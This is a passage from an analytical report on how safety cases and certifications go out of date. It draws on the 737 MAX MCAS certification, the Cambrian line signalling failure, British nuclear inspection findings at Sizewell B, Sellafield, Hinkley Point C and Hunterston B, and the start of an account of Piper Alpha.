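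Boeing also judged repeated MCAS activations to be no worse than one, because it assumed the crew would fully correct the trim each time. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS activated more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each activation until the last few, which they only partly corrected. The Ethiopian Airlines crew apparently used the cutout switches that disconnect the stabiliser's motor, but the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down and they had to keep pulling on the column. Data from the flight recorder suggest that the motor was reconnected about half a minute before impact, and MCAS then pushed the nose down again.

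One piece of evidence in Boeing's favour comes from the day before the Lion Air crash, when another crew flew the same aircraft with the same sensor fault. After several activations the captain used the cutout switches, and they landed safely. The procedure could therefore work, but the crew did not follow it immediately, as Boeing had assumed crews would. Boeing also had its own evidence that slower responses were dangerous. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* describes a scenario in which a test pilot's ten-second response had a "catastrophic" result.

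An accurate assessment would have been most useful to someone outside the design team. An FAA engineer who saw that the limit had risen from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and that a single sensor was in control, would have had good reason to question the "major" rating. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that greater FAA involvement would likely have led to a safer design. It made this judgement after two crashes, but the faults were not hard to find once people looked. FAA (2022), which summarises the review that returned the MAX to service, lists the single sensor, the repeated commands and the amount of stabiliser movement as the first three safety issues.

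### How a 1967 design stays certified

The FAA certifies a new type of aircraft against the safety standards in force at the time. When a manufacturer later changes the design, the changed product rule, 14 CFR 21.101, determines which standards apply. By default, the change and any part of the aircraft it affects must meet the standards in force when the manufacturer applies for approval of the change. The manufacturer can use an older standard if the change is not significant, if the change does not affect the part, or if meeting the new standard would be impractical or add little to safety. Only a "substantial" change requires a new type certificate.

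The MAX's certification basis was therefore a mixture of standards dating from 1967 to 2012, when Boeing applied. About 40 regulations had listed exceptions. FAA staff never doubted that the MAX qualified as a changed 737, and the panel agreed that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rules.

There are good reasons for such a rule. Airlines have flown the older parts of the design for decades and have had time to find many of their faults, which is not true of a new design. Recertifying a whole aircraft is expensive, and a manufacturer that had to do so after every improvement would make fewer of them, including ones that increase safety. Boeing also argued that differences between the NG and the MAX might confuse pilots who moved between them. This argument applies only to pilots who also fly the NG or have flown it. But some airlines, such as Air Canada, bought the MAX as their first 737,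 and the first officer on the Ethiopian flight had gone straight to the MAX without flying the NG first.

The main objection to the rule is that it lets a manufacturer divide a large change into many small ones and show that each is acceptable. The rule was meant to treat the whole aircraft as affected unless the manufacturer showed otherwise. Boeing instead started from the individual changes and presented each one separately. The FAA raised the cumulative effect of the changes when it considered how much training pilots would need. Boeing replied that there was no precedent for assessing it and that the guidance did not require it. The FAA accepted this answer on 26 January 2016, about two months before Boeing decided to expand MCAS.

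The rule also requires engineers to ask what a change affects, but not what could affect the change. The angle-of-attack sensors were the same as on the 737 NG and MCAS did not alter them, so they counted as unaffected, even though MCAS depended on them completely. The equivalent at the chemical works would be checking whether the new pump harms the alarm without checking what the pump does when the alarm fails.

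Boeing had to meet the latest version of the regulation on system safety, so standards from 1967 are a less convincing explanation for the crashes. However, the FAA's guidance on meeting that regulation dated from 1988, and an advisory group had proposed replacing the guidance in 2001. A modern standard is little help if engineers apply it to one component at a time. Boeing would have had to examine the whole aircraft to get a completely new certificate, but that would have cost much more.

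The panel recommended something in between. Manufacturers could still certify changed aircraft, but would have to analyse every change at the level of the whole aircraft, including its crew, in proportion to the change's likely effect. They would also have to consider the parts that affect a change. The FAA would need criteria, which it lacked, for deciding when an old design can no longer support modern safety features. This seems the best of the three options, though the panel did not estimate its cost, and manufacturers and regulators would still argue about how deeply to analyse a given change.

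### What manufacturers now have to disclose

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Section 105 directs FAA to require manufacturers of large airliners to disclose safety-critical information when they apply for a new or amended type certificate, and to keep disclosing it afterwards. The requirement covers systems that move the flight controls without a command from the crew, which would include MCAS. Basing disclosure on what a system does is better than basing it on the system's severity class, because Boeing's "major" rating had kept MCAS from closer scrutiny.

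FAA has been slow to carry out this part of the law, issuing an interim policy in November 2023, almost three years after the Act. According to Broderick's *New FAA Policy Would Mandate 'Safety Critical' Changes As 'Major'*, a draft defined any safety-critical change to an existing design as major. ("Major" here refers to the size of the design change, not the severity class.) In January 2024 FAA proposed a permanent regulation with the same continuing duty to disclose. The U.S. Department of Transportation describes this regulation as implementing the Act. It is unclear whether FAA has since finalised it.

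The duty does not apply to supplemental type certificates, as FAA's *Submittal and Disclosure of Safety Critical Information by Applicants for Transport Category* makes clear. This gap matters for older aircraft. These certificates cover modifications to an existing design, often by a company other than the original manufacturer. Another firm had certified the MAX's optional head-up display this way, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review could not establish whether the display showed the warnings about disagreeing airspeed, altitude and angle-of-attack readings.

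A separate regulation, which took effect on 28 May 2024, extended the requirement for a safety management system (a formal process for finding and controlling hazards) to aircraft manufacturers (FAA, 2024). The panel had suggested such a system as one way to make safety staff independent of the designers, because each team at Boeing assessed the safety of the system it designed.

Through disclosure, FAA would learn of a change like the one to MCAS, but no one would be required to assess it together with all the other changes. That requirement depends on the changed product rule. In 2021 the Department of Transportation's inspector general recommended updating the rule to deal with new technology in old designs, and FAA agreed. The inspector general's office still listed the recommendation as open in June 2026.

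## Rail: British railway safety cases and the Cambrian line signalling failure

From 1994 to 2006, British railway companies had a legal duty to keep their safety cases up to date. The duty began with privatisation, when the government split the national railway between an infrastructure controller, which ran the track and signals, and separate companies that ran the trains.

Under *The Railways (Safety Case) Regulations 1994*, the infrastructure controller needed the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), then the safety regulator, to accept its safety case. Train operators needed the infrastructure controller to accept theirs. HSE had to be satisfied with the whole argument for health and safety, while the infrastructure controller checked only whether an operator's procedures would let it meet its own safety duties.

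A company had to revise its safety case "whenever it is appropriate", and could make small revisions without telling anyone. If a revision would make the case materially different from the last version sent to whoever had accepted it, the company generally needed acceptance first. A company making its tenth small revision had to compare the result with that version, not with the ninth revision, so it could not depart far from the accepted case in small steps.

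Companies also had to review the whole case at least every three years, and failing to follow its procedures was an offence. One defence was that following them would have been less safe and there had been no time to revise the case. A similar duty to follow the safety case would have covered the alarm at the chemical works, which nobody reset after the engineers revised the limit on paper.

In October 1999 two trains collided at Ladbroke Grove in west London, killing 31 people. New regulations in 2000 gave HSE the decision on every railway safety case and limited the infrastructure controller to making recommendations. Lord Cullen, who had earlier investigated the Piper Alpha fire, led the public inquiry into the collision. In 2006 the government included his recommendations on safety-critical work in the same regulations that abolished railway safety cases.

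### From safety cases to safety certificates

The main reason for abolishing railway safety cases was a European directive of 2004, which set up a common system of safety certificates so that train companies could work across borders. The Department for Transport's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety) Regulations* (2006) gives a second reason, which is that inspectors would spend less time reading safety cases and more time checking what companies did on the railway.

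| | Safety case, just before 2006 | Safety certificate, from 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| What the regulator accepts | The company's safety case | Its safety management system and its provisions for the British network |
| How long acceptance lasts | No fixed limit | Up to five years |
| Important changes | The regulator must agree beforehand | The company notifies the regulator |
| Scheduled re-examination | Every three years | At renewal |
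| Annual external audit | Required | Not required |
| Can the regulator revoke it? | No | Yes |

A company still had to maintain its safety management system, but it no longer needed the regulator's agreement before revising how it worked. In return, the regulator could now withdraw a certificate from a company that no longer met the conditions. Network Rail, by then the infrastructure controller, disliked losing the rule that made train operators comply with its safety case. The Department replied that the directive required the companies to cooperate as equals.

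The government's impact assessment contains some of the few published figures on the cost of keeping a safety case current, many of them from HSE's *Evaluation of The Railways (Safety Case) Regulations*. A train operator spent £70,000 to £120,000 on producing a safety case and getting it accepted. Each three-yearly review cost £11,000 to £35,000, and each material revision cost about £1,500 to £15,000. The assessment assumed one material revision every other year, so upkeep cost roughly £4,400 to £19,000 a year, or 6% to 16% of the cost of a new case. This excludes the annual audits and any unreported revisions.

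The benefits were harder to estimate. The assessment put the cost of deaths and injuries on the main line at £154 million a year, but could not determine how much of this the change would save.

The 2006 regulations ended safety cases for railway companies, but European signalling standards still required suppliers to write one for a new signalling system.

### Seven missing speed restrictions

The Cambrian lines run from Shrewsbury across Wales to Aberystwyth and Pwllheli. In 2011 they became the British pilot for the European Rail Traffic Management System, which replaces lineside signals with a screen in the driver's cab. A computer called the radio block centre sends each train its permission to move and its speed limits.

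In October 2017 the coastal branch had seven temporary speed restrictions, all near level crossings, to give people time to see an approaching train. Signallers at Machynlleth entered the restrictions into a subsystem called GEST, which passed them to the radio block centre. When the radio block centre restarted, it kept the permanent speed limits but lost the temporary ones, so GEST had to send those again. A signaller then compared the GEST screen with a printed list and, if they matched, clicked a button to let trains run.

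The radio block centre restarted itself just after 11 p.m. on 19 October. GEST did not resend the restrictions, but its screen showed all seven as loaded, so the signallers let trains run again. The next morning three trains passed over the affected line without their drivers reporting a problem. The fourth went through a 30 km/h restriction at about 80 km/h, and its driver reported a fault. Nobody was hurt, but at that speed a train would reach the crossing seven and a half seconds after coming into view, instead of the intended 20.

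*Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), by the Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), traces the failure to one part of the GEST program, the "Operation thread". This part sent restrictions to the radio block centre and updated the screen with the restrictions the centre held. When it stopped, the upload failed and the screen went on displaying old information. A corrupted database had probably stopped it, but RAIB could not be certain because staff had deleted the database and overwritten the logs while restoring the service.

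### The requirement that nobody wrote down

The signalling had to enforce speed limits to safety integrity level 4, the highest of four levels, which corresponds to about one dangerous failure in a billion hours. GEST met only level 2. Its supplier, Ansaldo STS (now part of Hitachi), intended the signaller's check to make up the difference.

Checking the screen can reveal a failed upload only if the display stays accurate when the upload fails. GEST therefore needed separate routes for sending restrictions to the radio block centre and for reporting back to the screen. Neither the system requirements nor the software requirements mentioned separate routes.

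Under the system requirements, the screen had to show the actual status of the restrictions at all times. The hazard log, which lists dangers and the measures against them, required the displayed data to be always consistent with the data in the radio block centre. But Ansaldo's engineers in France wrote the software requirements, while colleagues in Spain designed the software. RAIB thinks the Spanish team probably did not know that safety depended on two separate routes.

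Testing did not reveal the fault either. The requirement in the hazard log led to test 27, but that test could not show that the screen would stay correct if part of the software stopped. Ansaldo could not produce any written analysis of such a failure. Anyone who checked only that each safety requirement had a test would have found no problem with this one.

### A safety case that relied on an unfinished French system

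EN 50129, the signalling safety standard, calls for a safety case for a reusable product, another for its general type of application and a third for the particular installation. GEST had no product safety case. Ansaldo argued instead that a version of GEST for a new high-speed line between Paris and Strasbourg met its safety requirements, and that the changes made for Wales kept it safe. Network Rail countersigned the report containing this argument. The report did not mention that the French system was unfinished and its design might change.

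Lloyd's Register Rail, the project's independent safety assessor, made a comment of its most serious grade because it had seen no full independent assessment of the French version. Ansaldo replied that its client, the French national railway SNCF, had not asked for a product safety case, and sent SNCF's comments on a document about the whole French signalling system. Five of those comments concerned GEST, and the French project had closed all five. Lloyd's Register Rail accepted this and closed its own comment. If it had left the comment open, Network Rail's review panel would have seen more clearly that the project had departed from the standard process.

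Network Rail had little experience of this technology. It hired specialists and set up review groups, but it did not ask the groups or the assessor to examine GEST's requirements critically. RAIB thinks Network Rail, as the client, should still have recognised the gaps.

The French project then changed its design so that the radio block centre kept temporary restrictions through a restart. Track maintenance staff on the high-speed line managed these restrictions from a different site, so signallers would otherwise have had to ask them to check the screen after every restart. The change also removed the danger that later appeared in Wales, though this was not its purpose. Ansaldo could have made the same change on the Cambrian lines but thought it unnecessary because the signallers there checked the screen.

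### An original gap, with some staleness

The main problem in the Cambrian failure was that the safety case was wrong from the start. The fault was already in GEST when the system entered service in 2011. Even if Network Rail had correctly revised the safety case after every change to the Cambrian lines, it would still have lacked the missing requirement.

Part of the case did become outdated, however, because it relied on a comparison with the French system, which no longer had the design that the comparison assumed. Nobody had modified the equipment in Wales, so an ordinary modification procedure would not have prompted a review. Better tracking of the French project might have led a reviewer to ask why the French no longer needed the signaller's check. But Ansaldo supplied both systems and still saw no reason to change the Welsh one, so news of the French modification would probably not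 have been enough.

Network Rail was also relying on the signaller's check more than it should have. The radio block centre restarted itself 10 to 12 times a year, and software failures that affected trains were more than three times as frequent as the reliability target allowed. Temporary restrictions normally last no more than six months, but these dated from 2014 to 2016 and had stayed in place because Network Rail planned to close or upgrade the crossings. At 10 to 12 restarts a year, a six-month restriction would go through five or six, and one in place since 2014 about 30 or more. RAIB did not treat the restrictions' age as a cause, since the system should have handled them safely however long they lasted.

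The project had many safety records, including requirements, a hazard log, test reports and several layers of safety report, but much less documentation survived of how the software worked. Hitachi had to reverse-engineer GEST for the investigation, and RAIB never learned why the hazard analysis had missed the fault. Records of failures in service were also poor. A 2008 industry standard included a form for reporting failures of this kind of signalling, but its failure categories were left blank for lack of experience. They were still blank when a new standard replaced the 2008 one in 2016.

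### Repairs and recommendations

RAIB made five recommendations. It asked Network Rail to adopt a mandatory procedure for buying and modifying safety-critical software, covering change control and what to do when relying on a system someone else has accepted. It asked Hitachi to review its safety processes and to fix the fault on the Cambrian lines. The other two recommendations were about learning from software failures and keeping the data needed to investigate them.

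The Office of Rail and Road (ORR), which has regulated rail safety since 2006, reported progress in letters with the same title as RAIB's report. Stewart (2023) describes a new industry standard on the client's role. The standard mostly collects practices that projects should already have been following. It may help clients who do not know what to ask, but Lloyd's Register Rail did ask and then accepted a weak answer.

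The Cambrian radio block centre now recovers its temporary speed restrictions from memory that survives a restart. Stewart (2024) reports that Network Rail has used the new arrangement since May 2022, four and a half years after the failure. Until then, staff first re-entered every restriction by hand after a restart and sent out a test train. Later they restarted the system a second time and checked the data log. Tests showed that the modification had removed the fault, but nobody can test every combination of conditions, so the claim that the new software is safe rests mainly on compliance with the European software standards. The original project was also supposed to follow earlier versions of those standards, so the claim depends heavily on how thoroughly the assessors checked compliance this time.

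### Which changes need an independent assessor

A European regulation of 2013, known as the common safety method for risk evaluation and assessment, sets out when a railway change must have an independent assessment. The company that proposes the change applies the test. If the change could affect safety, the company uses expert judgement to decide whether it is "significant", considering:

- the worst credible outcome if the changed system fails
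- how new the technology is, to the industry or to the company
- how complex the change is
- whether the company could monitor the changed system and step in
- whether it could go back to the old system
- other recent safety-related changes that it judged not significant

For a significant change, the company must follow a formal process for identifying and controlling hazards, and an independent body must assess how it did so. For any other change, the company records its reasons and relies on its own safety management system.

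The last item on the list is meant to catch changes that are harmless alone but dangerous together, like the faster pump and the moved control room at the chemical works. It works only if the second team knows about the first team's change.

Companies have an incentive to call their changes insignificant, because a significant change requires an assessment that they have to pay for and wait for. The list has no numerical thresholds, so a company can usually defend either answer. The 50.59 test for US nuclear plants also relies on licensees to judge their own changes. Britain's 2006 regulations took a similar approach to new and altered equipment outside the European rules. An independent competent person, who could be one of the company's own staff, had to verify the equipment only if it created a new or significantly greater risk. The Department for Transport expected this to be fairly rare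 on heritage railways.

The test has some justification, because most changes to a railway are small and sending them all to an assessor would leave less time for the dangerous ones. But this also means that even honest companies would judge few changes significant, so a low share cannot show whether companies are under-classifying. A regulator could learn more by rechecking a random sample of the changes that companies judged not significant, as reviewers did with Dominion's paperwork at Millstone.

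Stricter classification would not have helped on the Cambrian lines. The signalling already had an independent assessor, and it would almost certainly have counted as significant because it was complex, new to Britain, and could kill someone at a level crossing if it failed.

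## British nuclear sites: what inspectors find when they check safety cases

Britain abolished safety cases for railway companies in 2006 but still requires them for nuclear sites. ONR inspects the sites and publishes summaries of its findings. These are the closest British equivalent to NRC's 1996 check of every American plant, but ONR's inspectors judge whether a site's procedures are adequate and seldom count mismatches.

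### Four licence conditions

A British nuclear site licence has 36 standard conditions. Most set a goal and leave the licensee to write its own procedures for reaching it. Four of the 36 directly affect whether a safety case stays current.

| Condition | What the licensee must do | Example from the chemical works |
|---|---|---|
| 14, safety documentation | Have adequate procedures for producing and assessing safety cases, from design to decommissioning | Deciding who checks the overflow calculation |
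| 15, periodic review | Review and reassess safety cases periodically and systematically | Noticing that one operator now covers two buildings |
| 22, modifications | Justify the safety of a proposed modification in adequate documents | Analysing the faster pump before fitting it |
| 23, operating rules | Produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, and set limits from it | Setting the alarm at 5,000 litres |

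Condition 20 does the job of condition 22 for a plant under construction, such as Hinkley Point C in Somerset.

### How a licensee gets a modification approved

ONR's guide for inspectors, *LC 14*, revised in January 2026, describes the checks a safety document should go through. The licensee first categorises the document by its safety significance. Peer reviewers then check that the hazards are properly identified and that the assumptions and methods are accepted ones. In the higher categories, the document may also need an assessment by people who neither wrote it nor run the plant, after which the licensee's nuclear safety committee considers it. Managers must approve the document before the work starts.

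ONR can also block a modification until it agrees. Before licensing Hinkley Point C, ONR found that the proposed categories left this power unclear, but that the licensee's procedures under condition 20 provided it.

The category depends on the hazard, not the risk. Even if engineers at the chemical works thought an overflow very unlikely with the new pump, they would have to base the category on how much harm the solvent could do if they had misjudged the pump or fitted it badly. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation as "major" because it assumed pilots would respond in time. Under the British approach, Boeing would have had to consider that MCAS could crash the aircraft if that assumption was wrong.

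This approach probably subjects some modifications to more checking than their risk warrants. In November 2025, a government taskforce criticised British nuclear regulation more broadly. It found that regulation involved more process than the risks warranted and that safety cases had grown in volume and complexity, according to *Reforming nuclear regulation* (Innovation News Network, 2026), in which ONR explains its response to the taskforce. The government accepted all 47 of the taskforce's recommendations in March 2026.

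ONR also tells inspectors to check that licensees document and control how a new or revised safety case affects every other relevant one. This matters most at sites like Sellafield in Cumbria, where many facilities share power, water and other services.

### The 2026 guidance

In the guidance that ONR reissued in June 2026, a table sets out the qualities of a good safety case and the symptoms of a poor one. Several symptoms are signs of a stale case:

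- The case does not reflect the actual state of the facility. The builders may have departed from the design, the licensee may have controlled modifications badly, or the authors may not know the plant.
- The authors have not considered the cumulative effect of several modifications.
- The case for an ageing facility describes it as built.
- The authors have not taken proper account of operating experience.
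- The authors have put off shortfalls that the licensee could easily fix, in a plan with uncertain dates.

ONR says it based the list on previous experience, so its inspectors have presumably seen all of these at real sites. It gives no figures for how often.

The guidance also has a new two-sentence passage on artificial intelligence. A safety case should disclose where and how its authors used AI, such as to draft text, assemble arguments or carry out safety analysis. The dutyholder should oversee the work well enough to be sure that the material suits its purpose and that safety is assured. The passage is a stopgap until ONR revises its Safety Assessment Principles, the main standards by which it judges safety cases. Public consultation on the revision closed on 18 September, and ONR expected to publish the final version in December, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public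 invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026).

ONR does not set a separate rule for using AI to update a safety case. A language model could redraft every affected page within minutes of a modification, but a reader might well mistake the new pages for evidence that someone had looked at the plant.

### Sizewell B's third ten-year review

Under condition 22, engineers ask whether a modification is safe. They have no reason to ask whether the unmodified parts of the plant would meet today's standards, or whether the licensee finished the improvements it promised ten years ago. A periodic safety review is supposed to cover those two questions.

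The first step in ONR's model timetable is for the licensee to have a plan ready, about two years before it submits the review. ONR gives its decision about a year after submission, and the licensee should normally have made the necessary improvements by then. Any remaining improvements should be complete within three years of submission.

Sizewell B in Suffolk is Britain's only operating pressurised water reactor. Its owner, EDF, began the third review in 2021 and submitted it in January 2024. EDF identified 42 issues significant to nuclear safety and 295 of low significance. It did not think it had to resolve any of them before ONR's verdict, and it concluded that the plant was safe to run until at least 2035. EDF's own independent assessors examined the review, and its nuclear safety committee supported it.

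ONR's specialists were less satisfied. ONR's *Assessment of the Third Periodic Safety Review (PSR3)* (2025) reports that they judged the review adequate in 12 of their 15 assessments, including all the engineering ones. They judged it inadequate in the other three, which covered fault analysis, hazards from inside the plant and hazards from outside it. ONR rated seven of the 15 assessments amber, meaning that it would seek improvement, so at least four of the 12 in which the review was judged adequate were rated amber.

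The fault analysis inspector saw evidence that EDF was updating its existing calculations when the plant changed, so in that respect the safety case was current. But EDF had not shown that it had compared the calculations with modern standards. It argued that the case, written about 30 years earlier, was still essentially fit for purpose, and that previous reviews had considered the standards of their day. The inspector did not accept this as evidence for the third review.

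Another inspector looked at hazards that EDF had left out of its numerical risk estimates, in some cases because they seemed too rare to matter. EDF had not examined these hazards closely enough to show that the reasons for leaving them out still held. A modification can invalidate those reasons without affecting anything in the estimates, so engineers will not find the omitted hazards by searching the estimates for affected items.

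EDF had also not finished some safety-significant work from its second review. ONR had given its verdict on that review in January 2015, and its guidance normally allows two years for improvements. The outstanding work was therefore about eight years late. EDF replied that the remaining risk was lower than at the time of the second review and did not require an immediate response.

ONR sent EDF an enforcement letter, required it to resubmit two of the main reports, and raised 16 findings. It also concluded that EDF's procedures under condition 15 were inadequate. It planned to inspect, no later than January 2028, how promptly EDF was dealing with shortfalls. Until EDF resubmitted the reports, ONR could not say whether Sizewell B was suitable for operation from 2025 to 2035, but it saw no immediate safety concern that required a shutdown.

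This is strong evidence that a ten-year review can be poor and that a company's internal checks can miss the problem. It is weaker evidence about the safety case, because the fault analysis inspector had assessed EDF's review and not the case itself, which may be sound.

The review's cut-off date, 1 April 2021, was also almost four years before ONR's decision. ONR's fuel specialist accepted that EDF had shown that, on that date, the risk from the fuel and core was as low as reasonably practicable, but had to look separately at what EDF had done since.

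EDF carries out interim "health reviews" of the safety case at its older gas-cooled reactors during each ten-year review period, but at Sizewell B it did the whole review at the end. More frequent reviews might help, but ONR had found some of the same shortfalls in the ten-year reviews of the gas-cooled reactors, so the interim reviews had evidently not prevented them.

EDF also has a "safety case anomalies process" for problems that come to light between reviews. ONR cited its confidence in this process when it let the station keep running. Neither organisation appears to publish a count of the anomalies, though a count would be useful because it would include problems that staff found outside reviews and inspections. The 337 issues from the ten-year review don't provide this count, since many are possible improvements rather than errors in the safety case.

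In August 2026, ONR's *Consent to Start up the Sizewell B Reactor* (2026) recommended letting the station restart after its planned shutdown. Two months later, the Chief Nuclear Inspector's annual report still listed Sizewell B's periodic review among the matters needing improvement, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear regulator says sector safe and secure but calls for stronger leadership* (2026).

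### What inspectors found elsewhere

After an inspection, ONR rates each licence condition it checked. Green means it will take no formal action. It can also raise a "regulatory issue", graded from Level 1 (the most serious) to Level 4, to track a shortfall. The table shows seven recent results that bear on whether safety cases were current or in use.

| Date | Site | Finding | Rating | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
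| November 2021 | Sellafield | Unclear links between safety case procedures and other procedures, including those for modifications | Green | Three Level 4 issues |
| September 2023 | Hinkley Point C | Weak records of unfinished work on the safety case | Green | Two Level 4 issues |
| March 2024 | Sellafield | Much of the guidance for safety case authors was old and unreviewed | Green | One Level 4 issue |
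| January 2025 | Sizewell B | Parts of the ten-year review inadequate, old improvements overdue | Amber in 7 of 15 assessments | Enforcement letter |
| September 2025 | Hinkley Point C | A crane software modification only partly implemented | Green | Existing Level 4 issue kept open |
| Late 2025 | Sizewell B | Feedwater system run in line with its safety case | Green | None |
| June 2026 | Hinkley Point C | Design changes under control, with minor points to improve | Green | None |

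In 2021 the Sellafield site's operator, Sellafield Limited, had just rewritten its safety case procedures, drawing on the Nimrod Review. ONR (2021) judged the new procedures broadly in line with its expectations, but the company had to explain how they linked to other licence conditions. Many of the improvements the company was already planning concerned these links, including the one with condition 22. If that link is weak, the plant could be modified without the safety case being updated.

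By March 2024 the company had nearly finished updating the procedures, but not the detailed guidance that authors were supposed to use with them. ONR's *Sellafield* (2025) records a concern about "how or even if" authors used the guidance. The work would take several years, and a planned improvement to the site-wide safety case had not started. The inspector still rated the company green, because it had found most of the shortfalls itself and had made good progress on others.

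ONR had chosen this inspection partly because Sellafield was under "enhanced regulatory attention" for "nuclear safety case adequacy and currency". Sellafield got a green rating for its safety documentation while it was under this extra scrutiny. The two judgements are compatible, since the scrutiny is about the state of the safety cases and the rating is about whether formal action would help. But anyone who read only the rating would get the wrong idea of how good the cases were.

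ONR (2026) describes a more direct comparison of a safety case with a plant. At Sizewell B in late 2025, inspectors checked samples of training records, operating rules, alarm instructions, valve tests and maintenance against the safety case's claims about the system that feeds water to the steam generators. They gave green ratings for all six licence conditions they checked. ONR thus found that staff were carrying out this part of the safety case properly. In the same year it found parts of EDF's ten-year review inadequate, so a site can follow its safety case faithfully without having shown that the case meets modern standards.

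At Heysham 2 in Lancashire in 2020, ONR noted that the maintenance requirements for the plant that treats the fuel pond's water did not come from its safety case. The records that inspectors sampled showed the plant running reliably, but engineers revising the safety case would have had no sure way of knowing which maintenance tasks to change.

### A crane at Hinkley Point C

The polar crane at Hinkley Point C runs on a circular track inside the reactor building. Builders are using it now, and operators will later use it for lifts where an accident could have nuclear consequences. Software in two programmable controllers operates the crane, and a separate hardwired safety system backs up the software.

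In July 2024 inspectors learned that engineers were changing the crane's software "live" as they found faults during factory and commissioning tests. This is normal for a construction crane, but a contractor then has to develop and qualify a version of the software for nuclear use, and that version will lack any live change the contractor overlooks. ONR raised a Level 4 issue to track whether the changes carried over.

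The inspectors returned in September 2025 and traced two modifications, one in each controller, from the discovery of the fault to the final test. According to ONR's *Hinkley Point C* record of the visit, one had been only partly implemented. The contractor, Amentum, found the root cause and promised to check other modifications for the same problem. The inspector believed that later tests on the crane would have caught the error, and warned against taking short cuts in the process.

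A sample of two is too small to estimate a rate, but one failure in it suggests that the problem was not extremely rare. If only one modification in 20 had been partly implemented, an inspector who picked two at random would have had about a 10% chance of finding one.

Amentum also had no written procedure for impact analysis or for regression testing (repeating earlier tests after a change to check that nothing else has broken). The inspector was satisfied that Amentum was doing adequate regression testing, but kept the issue open until the company documented how it did this. All three licence conditions received a green rating.

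The other Hinkley Point C inspections had less serious findings. In ONR's *Hinkley Point C* record from September 2023, the inspector found it hard to trace some of the work that the safety case had deferred back to the gaps that had prompted it. ONR (2024) traced hazard protection requirements from the safety case through construction documents and, where possible, to the installed equipment, and rated the result green. In June 2026 inspectors spent two days examining how the site controls design changes during installation and commissioning. ONR's *Hinkley Point C* record of this visit describes the changes as controlled and timely.

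Hinkley Point C has not started operating, so these findings concern whether its first operational safety case will match the plant on the day it starts, not whether a case was kept up to date in service. Errors from before the start of operation lasted for decades at Millstone and for years on the Cambrian lines.

### How typical are the examples?

ONR's *Chief Nuclear Inspector’s annual report on Great Britain’s nuclear industry* (2025) says that most of its inspections in 2024/25 confirmed good compliance. Of 16 supplier inspections, 12 received green ratings and four received amber.

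But the share of green ratings is a poor estimate of the share of safety cases that are current. Inspectors gave a green to the partly implemented crane software and to Sellafield's old guidance. They judge how serious a shortfall is and whether the licensee will fix it, so they can give a green despite a known mismatch. An inspection may also cover only procedures, or only one of a power station's many systems.

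The choice of what to inspect biases the results in the other direction. ONR directs its effort by risk and tells inspectors to check a licensee's history with safety cases before planning a visit. The second Sellafield inspection followed up problems from the first, and the crane inspection followed up the live changes.

ONR's measure of "adequacy and currency" addresses the question more directly than its ratings do. A score for every site, published each year with the reasons, would at least show whether the problem was growing. A site's overall attention level depends on much besides its safety cases. ONR put Hartlepool power station in County Durham under enhanced attention for several reasons, one of which concerned the production of adequate safety cases. Dalton (2026) reports in *UK Regulator Places Hartlepool Nuclear Station Under Extra Scrutiny* that ONR moved the station to the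 highest level in March 2026. But according to nuclear-news, the growing number of events there mainly concerned workers' health and safety, and ONR still considered the station safe to operate.

### Hunterston B: cracks in the graphite

A safety case at Hunterston B in Scotland went out of date because the reactor aged. The station's two advanced gas-cooled reactors started up in the 1970s. Each core is a stack of several thousand graphite bricks, with vertical channels for the fuel and control rods. Nobody can replace the bricks, and over decades radiation changes their shape and the coolant gas slowly removes some of their mass. The stresses inside the bricks eventually reverse, and cracks start at the slots where neighbouring bricks lock together.

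A few cracked bricks do no harm, but enough of them might let the channels distort during a severe earthquake and prevent the control rods from dropping in to shut the reactor down. EDF had expected cracking, and the safety case for Reactor 3 allowed up to 350 cracked bricks during the operating period it covered.

In March 2018, EDF shut down Reactor 3 for an inspection. Cameras lowered into a sample of the channels showed more cracks than EDF's models had predicted, and EDF estimated that there were about 370 in the whole core. The safety case no longer covered the reactor's condition, although neither the case nor the reactor had been modified.

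The limit and the inspections revealed the problem. Engineers had identified an assumption in the safety case that would eventually become false, set a numerical limit for it, and arranged for someone to keep measuring. The Nimrod's safety case, by contrast, included a leak rate for fuel couplings that nobody compared with the service records. The method works only for changes that engineers have foreseen and can measure. Here they had foreseen the cracks but not how fast the cracks would appear.

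EDF then wrote a new case that allowed more cracks, based on further modelling and tests of how a damaged core would behave in an earthquake. Opponents of the restart complained that EDF was moving the limit to suit the reactor, and EDF did stand to gain from a higher limit. But the earlier limit of 350 cracks was below the number at which anyone expected the control rods to jam, and better analysis can justify using up some of that margin. ONR's own specialists assessed the new case before agreeing to it.

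The new case was valid for much less than the ten years between periodic reviews. ONR let Reactor 4 run for about four months from August 2019 before EDF had to stop and inspect it again. Reactor 3, which had been out of service for nearly two and a half years, was allowed about six months from August 2020. When a plant's condition is changing quickly, the sensible interval between reviews depends on how fast the damage grows. For a reactor near the end of its life, repeating the work may cost more than the electricity is worth. EDF had closed both reactors by January 2022, and the last fuel left the site on 20 February 2025.

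The same problem affects EDF's four remaining gas-cooled stations. In December 2024 EDF extended each station's life by one or two years. ONR found no significant new obstacle, but agreed that graphite was a significant challenge and told EDF that longer operation would need substantial investment in safety cases.

A safety case can also become outdated because conditions outside the site change. In 2023 ONR asked 14 dutyholders, responsible for 32 sites, whether their safety cases took account of recent climate projections, and it inspected five sites in 2024. It found no fundamental problem with the sites' present safety against external hazards, but concluded that dutyholders would have to make their facilities more resilient to the climate expected in the medium and long term.

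## Offshore oil and gas: five-yearly reviews, inspection findings and costs

British offshore operators must review their safety cases at least every five years, twice as often as nuclear sites usually do, but their regulator examines the results much less closely than the nuclear regulator does. This arrangement resulted from the Piper Alpha disaster.

Piper Alpha started producing North Sea oil in 1976. Its operator, Occidental, later added equipment to process gas, but the firewalls between the platform's modules could not withstand an explosion. On 6 July 1988 the night shift started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Hydrocarbons leaked and exploded, the firewalls gave way, and the fire then burst gas pipelines connecting Piper Alpha to other platforms. The disaster killed 167 people.

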